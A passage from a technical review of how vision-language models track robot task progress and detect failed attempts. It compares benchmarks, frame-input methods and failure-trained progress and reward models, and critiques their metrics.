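Answering "finished" every time would be 82 to 83% accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash was only slightly more accurate, and it classified more than 70% of unfinished attempts as finished. Some of these may be small errors, such as a prediction of 91 for an attempt labeled 88. Even so, anyone who chose a robot monitor by accuracy would pick the model in this table that misses the most failures.

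### Progress from a single image

*PROGRESSLM* (January 2026) tests models on 3,325 images from 240 robot recordings. Each model receives a demonstration of the whole task, either as pictures or as written steps, and a single image from partway through an attempt, so it can't count frames to estimate progress. It then estimates progress from the image, or answers "N/A" if the image and the demonstration don't match.

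The researchers tested 14 models. The table shows the error on a 100-point scale and the rank correlation with true progress for four of them and for ProgressLM-3B, a small model the team trained for this task.

| Model | Error, pictures | Correlation, pictures | Error, text | Correlation, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 0.894 | 23.6 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 | 0.807 | 25.1 | 0.519 |
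| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0 | 0.600 | 38.9 | 0.416 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 65.2 | −0.223 | 39.5 | 0.103 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 13.8 | 0.901 | 21.2 | 0.639 |

Written demonstrations are harder because the model has to work out what the scene should look like after each step. In one example, the robot handles a pot lid twice, and the model can tell the two moments apart only by checking whether a pumpkin is still in the pot.

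Changing the camera angle shows how much a model relies on matching similar pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's correlation fell from 0.839 to 0.507 when the image was taken from a different angle than the demonstration. GPT-5's correlation stayed at 0.894, but its error rose from 14.6 to 20.5.

Some models gave nearly the same answer whatever the image showed, often 0%, 50% or 100%. If a model gives the same answer for a whole recording, its rank correlation is undefined, because there is no order to compare. Correlation should therefore come with a plot of the answers, or at least a count of the distinct values.

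The benchmark provides little evidence about failed attempts because its recordings are human demonstrations in which progress mostly rises. Its closest test of hallucination uses mismatched examples, which the researchers made by changing either the demonstration or the image. The correct response to these is "N/A", but most models still gave a progress score for many of them. A missed grasp is different because it can happen during the right task, and the correct response is then a low score.

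Rewarding "N/A" can favour models that refuse too often. InternVL3.5-38B was relatively good at recognising mismatches, but it answered "N/A" to 37.1% of the valid examples with picture demonstrations and 43.1% of those with text.

### Questions about events and failures

Asking a model questions about a video avoids having to assign a number to partial progress. *ECBench* (2025), a test of first-person video understanding, includes questions in which a false assumption or common sense points to the wrong answer. *EgoIllusion* (2025) uses questions meant to trigger false reports of sights or sounds in first-person videos of people. Such tests can catch models that rely on the question more than the video, but a model's answers about a person's hand reaching for a cup are weak evidence of whether it can detect that a robot's gripper missed one.

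*RoboBench* (2025) is closer to robot monitoring, because part of it tests whether models can diagnose failures in planning and execution. But a question about what went wrong reveals that there was a failure. A model could choose the right explanation for a missed grasp and still report that the grasp succeeded when describing the same video without that hint.

A fair set of questions would cover both successful and failed attempts without revealing which is which. It is also necessary to have the model describe the video in its own words, since it may answer direct questions correctly but invent events in its descriptions.

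### A language model as the judge

Checking free-form descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model to do it. In the ROVER experiment, GPT-4.5 received each frame description with a written record of the simulator's state and checked whether the description contained anything verifiably true or false. The error rate is the share of frames with at least one false statement.

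This method accepts different wordings of the same fact, but it favours vague descriptions. "The robot continues with the task" may contain nothing that can be checked against the simulator. Longer descriptions also have more chances to be wrong. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, the error rate is 5% for descriptions with one statement and 19% for those with four. Schroeder and colleagues partly correct for vagueness by also reporting a success rate, the share of frames with at least one true statement and no false ones.

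The researchers checked 200 of GPT-4.5's judgements by hand and agreed with 195 (97.5%). If the examples were a random sample, the true agreement rate is probably between 94% and 99%. This is good evidence that the judge is usually right. But they give no breakdown, so we can't tell whether the judge is equally reliable for ROVER and the baselines, or for ordinary frames and failed grasps.

If 40 of the 200 descriptions contained a false statement, and all five disagreements were cases where GPT-4.5 accepted one, it would have missed one in eight false descriptions despite agreeing with people 97.5% of the time.

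If the judge's mistakes are evenly spread, they have little effect on the main comparison. With a 2.5% chance of misjudging any description, true error rates of 10% and 30% would appear as 12% and 31%, so the large differences between ROVER and the baselines on failed attempts would remain. Small differences on successful attempts are less certain, especially if the judge is more accurate on one method's writing style than another's.

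The check covered only frame descriptions. GPT-4.5 also answered the questions about events, and Schroeder and colleagues report no separate check of those answers. A more informative check would cover 50 examples from each combination of the three methods and three types of state, 450 in total.

On real robots, the judge usually has no simulator record, so it needs either human labels or the video itself. If it uses the video, it may make the same mistake as the model it is judging. For example, if both are biased toward reporting successful grasps, their agreement is not evidence that the robot is holding a mug.

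### What a useful report should include

At a minimum, researchers should report results for each combination of state type and frame count. An average over all frames can hide errors during a missed grasp, and separate averages for state type and frame count can't show whether long inputs make those errors worse. The ROVER experiment includes this breakdown, but the three progress benchmarks above don't vary frame count in this way.

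Each result should also come with the number of separate videos behind it, because neighbouring frames share much of the same information. If a model misses the mistake in 5 of the 25 ReSTEP bottle test episodes that contain one, its miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 39%.

Precision should come with the share $\pi$ of events that really happened. If the model reports a fraction $R$ of the real events and a fraction $F$ of the events that didn't happen, then

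$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

If a model reports $R=95\%$ of the events that happened and $F=20\%$ of those that didn't, its precision is 83% when half of the events in the test happened and 35% when only a tenth did. The model is equally prone to false reports in both cases, so researchers should publish $F$ as well as precision and recall.

Evaluators should also give the timing error for each event in seconds and say whether the model was early or late. An average isn't enough, because one report four seconds early and another four seconds late would average to zero. In the earlier example, the model reported a pickup at frame 8 instead of frame 20, which is about four seconds early at the ROVER videos' rate of about three frames per second. With a one-second tolerance, an evaluator would count this as a false report at frame 8 and, unless the model reports the pickup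 again near frame 20, a missed event there.

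## Giving the model fewer frames or a compact memory

Some false reports may depend on how the video is given to the model, so researchers have tried changing the input. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames, ROVER gives the model at most three at a time, and REMORA replaces old frames with a small memory that it updates as the robot works. GVL and ROVER use an unmodified VLM, but REMORA needs training.

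### Shuffling the frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of robot videos in order and asked it to estimate task progress. The model showed a monotonic progress prior, and they suggest that training on ordered video had taught it to use a frame's position as a clue. GVL removes this clue:

1. Reduce the recording to 30 frames.
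2. Put the first frame at the start of the prompt and label it 0%.
3. Add the other frames in random order, and tell the model that the order is random.
4. Have the model describe each frame and give a completion percentage, with its earlier answers still in the context.
5. Sort the percentages back into the order of the video.

Suppose frame 20 shows the gripper rising without the mug. When the frames are in order, the model could answer 65% by continuing its earlier series of percentages. Shuffling removes that series, because frame 20 might then follow a frame from the end of the video.

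The first frame stays in place because many robot videos also make sense backwards. A video of a robot picking up a mug looks much like a reversed video of it putting the mug down.

On demonstrations from RT-1, a collection of real-robot recordings, GVL's average value-order correlation (VOC) was 0.74. When the same model scored each frame in a separate prompt, the average was −0.08. Limiting the input to one frame made the scores worse, probably because the model had no other frames to compare it with.

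Longer prompts helped on harder tasks too. For 250 tasks with a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median VOC rose from 0.12 to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example of the same task. On 13 of these tasks, the average kept rising as examples were added, up to five examples, or 150 images. Extra frames can therefore help when they contain information the model needs.

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to detect success. They counted an attempt as successful if its VOC was above 0.5, reasoning that a model would have trouble sorting the frames of a failed attempt, which often contains repeated or irregular movements. On six simulated tasks, precision and recall were both 71%. With one solved example, precision rose to 85% and recall was 70%.

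When asked directly whether the robot had succeeded, the model had a precision of 33% and a recall of 73%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's description of the data, in which about half of the attempts succeeded. With 100 successes and 100 failures, the model would have correctly reported 73 successes, and a precision of 33% would then require 148 false reports of success, which is more than the number of failures. The study may have averaged scores over tasks with different success rates.

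The comparison without shuffling is better evidence. With the frames in order, successful and failed attempts had nearly the same distribution of VOC scores, so VOC couldn't separate them.

### What shuffling removes

A frame of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the robot is opening or closing it. Ma and colleagues note that repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring are also a problem, because a model can't recover a unique frame order from the images.

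An extreme case is the shell game, in which a player has to follow one of several identical cups as someone moves them around. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tests this with videos in which each swap lasts two seconds, so a model needs at least one frame per second to follow the swap. The final frame shows only identical objects, and shuffling the earlier frames would remove most of the information about which is which.

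Tests on newer models gave mixed results. In *HELP*, described in the previous section, Gemini 3.5 Flash was about twice as good at finding drops in progress with ordered frames as with shuffled ones. *ARS* gave Qwen3.6-27B every frame of each recording in a GVL-style prompt. Ordered frames worked better when the instruction didn't match the video. Shuffling made the estimates vary more, but they still didn't change in 70.5% of intervals.

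*ARS* also used the shuffled estimates to choose training data for a robot policy. The policy succeeded 34.1% of the time, less often than one trained on all the data. The selection kept only 14.8% of the data, so the lower success rate could come from having fewer examples as well as from poor estimates.

*VITA* (2025) reports that two trained models that process frames in order scored consistently higher than GVL on VOC, though this metric favours any method that tracks the passage of time.

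Shuffling also suits finished recordings better than live monitoring. A live monitor could shuffle the frames it has so far, but it would have to repeat the process whenever a new one arrived.

### Three frames at a time

ROVER keeps the frames in order. It is recursive, which means that the procedure can start a new copy of itself to handle part of a task. For "put the mug in the coffee machine", it could work like this:

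1. **Start the task.** The model receives the instruction and the first frame. It describes the frame and writes that the robot needs to grasp the mug.
2. **Open a subtask.** That sentence makes the software start a separate line of reasoning with the instruction "grasp the mug" and the latest frame, which counts as 0%. The other frames stay behind.
3. **Read the frames.** The model describes the current frame, estimates how much of the grasp is complete and requests the next frame. From the third frame on, its input contains the first frame of the subtask, the previous frame and the current one. The two older frames keep their descriptions and percentages.
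4. **Close the subtask.** When the model judges the grasp complete, the software returns only the last frame and its description to the main task.
5. **Open the next subtask.** The model writes that the robot needs to place the mug in the machine. The new first frame shows the mug in the gripper.
6. **Finish.** The main task ends when the placement is complete or the video runs out.

Suppose the gripper closes beside the mug at frame 13 and rises at frame 14. The input at frame 14 contains those two frames and the first frame of the grasp, so the model can check whether the mug has moved. If it hasn't, the model should not mark the grasp subtask as complete.

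The software weights each subtask equally when it combines the percentages. With two subtasks, a complete grasp is worth 50%, and if the robot never grasps the mug, the attempt can't score above 50% unless the model mistakenly marks the grasp as complete.

### What the window and the subtasks add

Schroeder and colleagues found that the three-frame window without subtasks did significantly better than giving the model the whole video in order. It also matched or beat GVL on short tasks, such as switching on an appliance or turning a knob. Adding subtasks helped most on tasks with several steps, such as picking up and placing an object.

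This makes sense because, without subtasks, the first frame in the window always comes from the start of the attempt. That frame still shows the mug on the counter while the robot is carrying it. Starting a new subtask replaces that frame with one of the mug in the gripper, which makes a later drop easier to notice.

Some of ROVER's advantage in progress correlation may also come from the scoring, since the reference values use the same equal shares. ROVER's prompt includes a similar example about moving cheese to a cabinet, while GVL's prompt has no such division. The error rate of the frame descriptions is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how progress is divided.

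The tests on 1,000 real-robot videos, described earlier, use frame order as the correct answer. On DROID, the correlation was −0.002 for GVL and 0.546 for ROVER, both with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues had found that in many DROID videos with low GVL scores, the camera missed the robot's motion or something hid the arm or object. ROVER can't recover what the camera didn't record, so part of its higher score probably comes from receiving the frames in order.

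On RoboNet, where robots move without clear goals, ROVER's correlation was 0.438 with GPT-4o, so a high score can even be a bad sign.

Very low scores may come partly from refusals and badly formatted answers, not just from estimates that ran backwards. Ma and colleagues report an average of −0.85 for GVL on RoboNet, and they say that refusals and badly formatted answers appear as scores of −1. This could help explain why their average is so far below the −0.212 in Schroeder and colleagues' test.

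### The cost of rereading frames

For a 240-frame video, a three-frame window reads at most $3\times240=720$ frames in total, counting a frame again each time it appears in the input. If the context instead grows by one frame at each step, the total is

$$1+2+\dots+240=\frac{240\times241}{2}=28{,}920,$$

or about 40 times as many. At Google's default of 258 tokens per frame, that is about 186,000 visual tokens for the window and 7.5 million for the growing context. With 480 frames, the window's total doubles to 1,440, while the other total roughly quadruples to 115,440.

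The difference in computation can be smaller, because a server can store its calculations for earlier frames and reuse them. ROVER also needs at least one response per frame. If each response takes a second, 240 frames take four minutes, which is too slow for live monitoring of a short task.

### A memory that updates with each frame

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* argues against short histories because they can leave out an event needed to interpret the current view. Its method, REMORA, takes only the current images as input and carries earlier information forward in a fixed-size memory.

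The memory has eight slots per camera, each holding a list of numbers. With every new frame, REMORA uses attention to compare the slots with the image and produce candidate contents, $C_t$. A gate $G_t$, with values between 0 and 1, then decides how much of the old memory $M_{t-1}$ to replace:

$$M_t=\operatorname{LN}\big((1-G_t)\odot M_{t-1}+G_t\odot C_t\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and LN rescales the result. For a stored value of 0.8, a candidate of 0.2 and a gate of 0.1, the new value before rescaling is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The model then incorporates information from the updated memory into the image features before estimating progress.

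A fixed-size memory can still lose an important event. If the gate stayed at 0.01, only about 5% of the original content would remain after 300 updates, ignoring the rescaling. At 0.001, about 74% would remain. Training also doesn't pass error signals from one frame's memory back to the previous frame's, so the model isn't directly trained to store details that matter only many frames later, although it could still learn to do so. *MomentMem* (2026) raises the related concern that compressing a long history may discard visual details needed for later actions.

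REMORA's other component, peak selection, chooses a progress estimate when the model is uncertain. The model assigns probabilities to 201 progress values from 0 to 1. Suppose a mug on the counter could mean that the robot has yet to wash it (30% progress, with probability 0.45) or has already returned it (90%, with probability 0.55). The average is 63%, which fits neither case. The median is 90%, but it would jump to 30% if the probabilities were swapped. REMORA finds the likely values, or peaks, and selects the one closest to its previous estimate. If that estimate was 32%, it selects 30% with either set of probabilities.

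The same rule can preserve a mistake. If REMORA has wrongly jumped to 90%, it will stay there as long as 90% remains one of the peaks, even if 30% becomes more likely.

The table compares REMORA with SARM on the two ReSTEP tasks. Errors are in percentage points, and correlations are with the annotated progress values. The last three rows show results with the memory replaced by four sets of images from the current moment and the recent past.

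| Method | Parcels, error | Parcels, correlation | Bottles, error | Bottles, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with the median instead of peak selection | 1.09 | 0.999 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 3.47 | 0.978 |
| Four moments over 0.1 seconds | 1.49 | 0.986 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Four moments over 1 second | 1.20 | 0.996 | Not tested | Not tested |
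| Four moments over 3 seconds | 1.14 | 0.997 | Not tested | Not tested |

REMORA had a lower error than SARM on both tasks, but on the bottles the difference was small and SARM had the better correlation. REMORA's estimates were also much smoother. Without peak selection, its error on the bottles would have been well above SARM's.

The only evidence for the memory itself comes from the parcel task, where it reduced the error by 3.3% compared with the three-second window. That test contains almost no mistakes, so the result is very little evidence about whether memory helps when a robot fails. It also isn't evidence against ROVER's window, because the windows in this comparison go back three seconds at most, while ROVER's always includes the first frame of the subtask.

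### When three frames are enough

Three frames can be enough to determine whether a robot is holding a mug. If the first frame of the subtask shows the mug on the counter, and the previous and current frames show the gripper rising without it, the robot isn't holding the mug, and another hundred frames of the approach would add little.

Suppose the robot has to put two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup of coffee. The first frame shows the cup, and the last two show an empty spoon above it. The sugar has dissolved, so the images don't show whether the robot has added one spoonful or two. ROVER could create a subtask for each spoonful, but the count would then depend on its text rather than the images.

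*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in robot policies. In one task, the robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button. A policy given only the current images sometimes pressed the button after one handful. A policy given regularly spaced earlier images as well sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, apparently replaying the demonstrations.

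The BPP method keeps only the frames in which an important event has just happened. About once a second, it gives Gemini 3 Pro the current image and the one from the previous query, and asks whether the event has occurred. If several answers in a row are "yes", BPP keeps only the first of those frames. Across four real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 53.6% with BPP, 12.8% with history sampled at regular intervals, and 14.4% with the current images alone.

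Mark and colleagues argue that long histories cause trouble because so many are possible. For example, a robot that misses the marshmallows twice produces a sequence that the demonstrations probably never contained. If it then succeeds, BPP can still store the same single event it would store for a clean demonstration. In a test on swapping mugs in a coffee machine, the policy with regular history caught up with BPP once it had enough demonstrations, so a lack of training data was at least part of the problem.

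BPP depends on the VLM's reports, though. In some marshmallow attempts, Gemini mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, and the robot pressed the button too early. The delay of three to five seconds per query also caused some failures. On the mug task, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with frames the VLM chose and 70% when the researchers supplied the needed frame. If each figure comes from 20 attempts, as the other results suggest, the difference is only two successful attempts.

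### Choosing which frames to keep

Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MemER*, separated the effect of choosing frames from the effect of having more of them. They trained a VLM to give a robot its next subtask and to nominate frames worth remembering. The VLM received the eight most recent moments and usually no more than eight selected ones. The table shows results from 20 attempts per task. Two of the versions added text to the memory.

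| Input | Objects found (of 60) | Found without extra searching (of 60) | Wrong scoops | Bottom shelf dusted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 32 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| 8 recent frames | 38 | 31 | 26 | 14 |
| 32 recent frames | 47 | 41 | 12 | 11 |
| 8 recent and selected frames | 59 | 57 | 1 | 20 |
| 8 recent frames and text | 40 | 28 | 10 | 16 |
| 8 recent and selected frames, and text | 59 | 49 | 13 | 20 |

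Giving the model the 32 most recent frames instead of 8 helped the robot search for objects and count scoops, but not dust the shelf. Selecting frames worked much better, with only about 16 frames. Useful frames could be minutes old, while the 32 most recent frames covered only about 16 seconds.

Selecting frames is difficult without training on the task. In a test on recorded attempts, GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 nominated too many uninformative frames and predicted the current subtask much less accurately than the trained model. BPP did better with a VLM that wasn't trained on the task, perhaps because its prompt named the event to look for.

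*KEMO* (2026) also stores frames from important events. On six real-robot tasks lasting 28 to 95 seconds, it improved total success by 23.6% over a policy without memory and did better than using evenly spaced or recent frames. These studies measure whether robots finish tasks, not how often a VLM describes something that didn't happen, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Bad subtasks and false text

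ROVER can also divide a task wrongly. If the model decides that the robot must open the lid of a coffee machine that has no lid, it may judge the next frames by progress on opening it, even though the robot is placing the mug. The extra subtask also makes grasping the mug count as a third of the task instead of half. Schroeder and colleagues name unnecessary and invalid subtasks as a limitation, but don't report how often they occur.

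Closing a subtask too early may be worse. If the model reports a grasp when the gripper is empty, the next instruction is "place the mug in the coffee machine", which implies that the robot is holding the mug. ROVER's prompt also repeats the description of a subtask's first frame at every later step. If that description wrongly places the mug in the gripper, the error stays in the input until the subtask ends, even though the three-frame limit removes old images.

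Sridhar and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own text can hurt its performance even when useful images are available. Adding earlier subtasks as text to the selected frames raised wrong scoops from 1 to 13. They found that the model relied too heavily on the latest subtask in its memory. When the robot retried a step or froze, the model tended to follow the usual order of steps from the demonstrations instead of the images.

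Text sometimes helps. When the model had only eight recent frames, adding text reduced wrong scoops from 26 to 10, probably because the text recorded earlier scoops that those frames didn't show. The published ROVER ablations don't test this trade-off. Researchers could test it by keeping the same three images, removing the older descriptions, and counting false grasps and missed steps separately.

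## Training models on failure, and checking them with separate detectors

Shortening a model's input doesn't teach it what a failure looks like, and some recurring errors appear even with only two images. Some researchers have tried to correct both problems by training models on failures or examples that resemble them. Others add a detector, a second model that only judges whether the robot has failed.

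### Two images in both orders

*A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's judgement of progress depends on the order of the images. The model receives two frames from one robot video and picks the one closer to completion. For example, one frame might show a mug on the counter and the other the same mug above the sink. The later frame comes second in the forward order and first in the reversed order. A model that always picks the second image therefore scores 100% forward and 0% reversed.

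The researchers compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One added a classifier head, a small network that picks an answer without writing text. Another trained the model to write out the differences between the images before answering, and the third combined the two. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Forward | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head only | 80.30 | 9.92 | 45.11 |
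| Written reasoning and classifier head | 84.43 | 16.34 | 50.39 |
| Written reasoning only | 83.80 | 90.33 | 87.07 |

The 70-point gap in the first row comes from a model that the researchers trained with a classifier head, not from an off-the-shelf VLM. The model picked the second image 80% of the time when that image was correct and 90% of the time when it was wrong, so it did slightly worse than guessing.

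A supplementary table suggests a smaller gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the classifier head, at about 70% forward and 53% reversed. The table labels its models as baselines, but the caption describes them as fine-tuned. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 10 to 30 image pairs, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues argue that training on answers alone lets a model use image order as a shortcut. But their dataset has equal numbers of forward and reversed pairs, so always picking the second image would be right only half the time. If the classifier head was trained on this balanced data, order wasn't a useful shortcut, and a problem with the training itself could explain the result just as well.

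### Which model scored 87%

The study attributes the 87.07% average to training on written reasoning alone. But in its main results table, the model with that training, STCR-CoT, scores only 68.3% to 77.8%, depending on how far apart the frames are, so those scores could not average 87%.

The supplementary results list the same three figures (83.80, 90.33 and 87.07%) for a model that had also completed a second stage of training, with the largest amount of data. In the main table, this model is named STCR-Tag and scores 82.4% to 88.7%. The 87.07% therefore probably measures both stages together, while written reasoning alone gave about 74%.

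The training data, called STCR-CoT, contains 34.7 million samples from recordings of real robots. The researchers kept every tenth frame and paired frames that were 5 to 16 steps apart. For the first stage, ByteDance's Seed1.6-Pro described how the two scenes differed, such as whether the gripper touched the object. The researchers removed pairs if a strong model contradicted itself when the two frames were swapped, and people checked a sample of 10,000 descriptions.

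The second stage trains the model only on the correct answer, which can be read directly from the order of the frames in the recording. When this data equalled 28.6% of the reasoning data, the model scored 34.6% in forward order and 94.2% in reversed order, a bias of about 60 points towards the first image. The gap shrank to 6.5 points when the proportion rose to 171.4%. Learning to write out its reasoning therefore didn't protect the model from order bias, and the larger second stage probably accounted for much of the reduction.

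These answers always label the later frame as closer to completion, so they are wrong if the robot drops the mug between the two frames. Training on such pairs can therefore remove a preference for the second image without teaching the model that progress can fall. Yang and colleagues also count a steadier rise in estimated progress as an advantage over VLAC, an earlier progress model, but a steady rise is correct only if the robot is succeeding.

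The benefits outside this task were mixed. On MMSI-Bench, which has 1,000 questions about multiple images, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 29.6% after both stages, but this gain is about as large as the sampling error. On CV-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.3% after the first stage and recovered to 75.3% after the second. Scores on its depth questions rose from 70.8% to 79.2%. On VSI-Bench, another spatial test, the final model scored 24.8%, below the 28.9% of the older VILA-1.5-8B.

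### Where negative examples come from

To learn to recognize failed attempts, a progress model needs negative examples, in which the robot doesn't complete the stated task. Real examples of failure are scarce, so researchers also make negative examples from successful videos.

| Negative example | How it might look for "pick up the mug" | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | The gripper misses the mug | An agreed progress value for each frame |
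| Changed instruction | A successful pickup, labelled "pick up the spoon" | Any mistake in the robot's movements |
| Clipped video | The recording stops before the gripper reaches the mug | What a robot does after a mistake |
| Reversed video | The robot lifts the mug, then puts it back | An uncontrolled slip or drop |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, avoid having to assign progress values to real failures. Their model, built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, learns from pairs of videos. If one video shows a successful pickup and the other a missed grasp, the model only has to learn that the first is better. It also learns to estimate progress and success for each frame. The three errors add up to one training loss:

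$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}.$$

Robometer's training set has more than a million recordings, including real failures, from 21 kinds of robot. The researchers also make negative examples by changing the instruction and setting the target progress to zero, or by reversing part of a video. For successful demonstrations, the target rises evenly with time, so elapsed time still counts as progress in this part of the training.

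The models in *RoboReward* score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. The real failures in their training data come from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people have scored. To create synthetic failures, the researchers cut successful videos short and use language models to write new instructions that an existing video satisfies only partly or not at all. A VLM then checks whether each example's score is right.

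VLAC learns to predict the difference in progress between two moments instead of a separate score for each. Its successor VLAC-CUT, which is part of *HELP*, also trains on real failures and recoveries that people have labelled. Its training data includes reversed stretches of video between labelled points, to discourage the model from assuming that later frames are always better.

### Why a reversed success isn't a failure

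ReWiND, a smaller progress model, relies on reversed video to imitate failed attempts, and Liang and colleagues use the same idea. They choose three frames in a successful recording, $t_1<t_2<t_3$, then play it forward from $t_1$ to $t_3$ and backward to $t_2$. If a ten-frame recording runs from frame 1 to frame 8 and back to frame 4, the target progress rises from 10% to 80% and then falls to 40%.

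This teaches a model that progress can fall, and that it can't estimate progress by counting frames. But every training image comes from a successful attempt, so none show a mug lying on its side after a slip, or an empty gripper still moving towards the sink.

A missed grasp is even harder to imitate because successful demonstrations normally don't show a gripper closing on air. Playing them backwards, cutting them short or changing the instruction can't add that image. A model could therefore learn to recognise all three kinds of synthetic failure and still describe an empty gripper as holding the mug.

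### What training changed on failed attempts

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 recordings that weren't in its training data. The recordings show six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six were also absent from the training data. The researchers used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The table compares versions of the model, with VOC calculated only on successful attempts.

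| Training | VOC | Ranking ($\tau$) | Average score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubled while VOC barely changed, which is further evidence that VOC can't measure whether a model recognises failure. Comparisons helped even without real failures, and adding real failures helped further.

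Some of the second gain could come from having more data. In a similar simulator experiment, the researchers added 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successful ones, and the ranking score rose from 0.74 to 0.92. They didn't test a model trained on the same number of extra successes instead.

How a model trains on failures also matters. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary Qwen3-VL on about 11,000 recordings that included failures and corrections. It reached a VOC of 0.73 but a ranking score of only 0.10. Robometer reached a ranking score of 0.80 after fine-tuning on the same data. It had already trained on a much larger collection, so the comparison doesn't show which part of its training made the difference.

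The evidence in *RoboReward* is less encouraging for synthetic failures. The table shows the average error of the 4-billion-parameter model on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on synthetic failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark, which contains many examples made the same way. It made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. But all three models had also trained on real RoboArena failures, so the synthetic ones may have added little new information. Testing on real failures from a different robot would show whether synthetic failures help when a model hasn't trained on real ones from that robot.

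Both studies also used their models' scores as rewards to train real robots. With the larger RoboReward model, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Success on the two tasks reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, but only 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each result comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

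In tests by Liang and colleagues, Robometer's scores raised a policy's success rate on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object. This is surprising because the model was trained on examples with changed instructions, and it suggests that what a model learns from such examples doesn't always transfer to new scenes.

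The poor results with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 show why developers' own figures need to be checked by outside tests. The model ranked 11th of 22 in *RoboReward*. Google's July 2026 results for its successor, described earlier, are overall figures, so they don't show how often the newer model mistakes a failed attempt for a success.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A model can catch every failure by rejecting every attempt, so a useful report gives both the share of failed attempts that the model accepts (missed failures) and the share of successful attempts that it rejects (false alarms).

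Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 real-robot attempts at seven tasks, of which 70 failed. Robometer's average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, 0.33 for GPT-5 mini and 0.16 for VLAC. These numbers are hard to interpret without the two rates. If F1 treats failure as the event to detect, and we pool the seven tasks, a detector that rejected all 100 attempts would score

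$$F_1=\frac{2\times70}{2\times70+30}\approx0.82.$$

A score of 0.81 could come from a detector that catches 48 of the 70 failures with no false alarms, or from one that catches 68 but wrongly flags all 30 successes as failures.

The estimates below are calculated from accuracy and F1 scores on the benchmark in *HELP*, using the same method as before for telling finished from unfinished attempts.

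| Model | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, frames in order | 71–73% | 0–2% |
| VLAC-CUT | 27–32% | 12–13% |
| RoboReward | 6–13% | 69% |
| Robometer | 2–9% | 90% |

Robometer and RoboReward missed few failures, but mainly because they rarely rated any attempt as finished. Robometer estimates progress as a weighted average over ten levels, so a little uncertainty can pull a successful attempt below the benchmark's threshold of 90. The test also uses this estimate instead of Robometer's separate prediction of success, so the 90% result probably reflects the threshold more than what the model can recognise.

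VLAC-CUT had the best balance between false alarms and missed failures, perhaps partly because it was trained on labels from the same project. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold on separate videos, for example to give 5% false alarms, and then compare how many failures each model misses.

### A VLM trained only to detect failure

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that outputs only success or failure. The detector joins several frames into one image and passes that image to PaliGemma 2, a 3-billion-parameter VLM. After fine-tuning the VLM, they attached three small classifiers to different layers of its language model. Each classifier gets one vote and the VLM's answer gets two, so the classifiers can overrule the VLM only if all three agree.

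The training failures are successful demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction, such as a robot turning a block right when the instruction is to turn it left. The published tables treat success as the positive class, so one minus recall is the false-alarm rate, the share of successes flagged as failures. We can work out the missed failures from the other scores. The simulator rows use one camera, and the real-robot rows use two.

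| Model | Test | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | Simulator | 59% | 8% |
| I-FailSense | Simulator | 13% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | Real robots | 9% | 40% |
| I-FailSense, trained in the simulator | Real robots | 8% | 68% |
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on real robots | Real robots | 21% | 30% |

Training I-FailSense worked well in the familiar simulator but not on real robots. The simulator-trained version rejected most successful real-robot attempts, and even with classifiers trained on real video, it was no more accurate overall than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to classify attempts as successes in the simulator and as failures on real robots, so its bias also varies with the setting.

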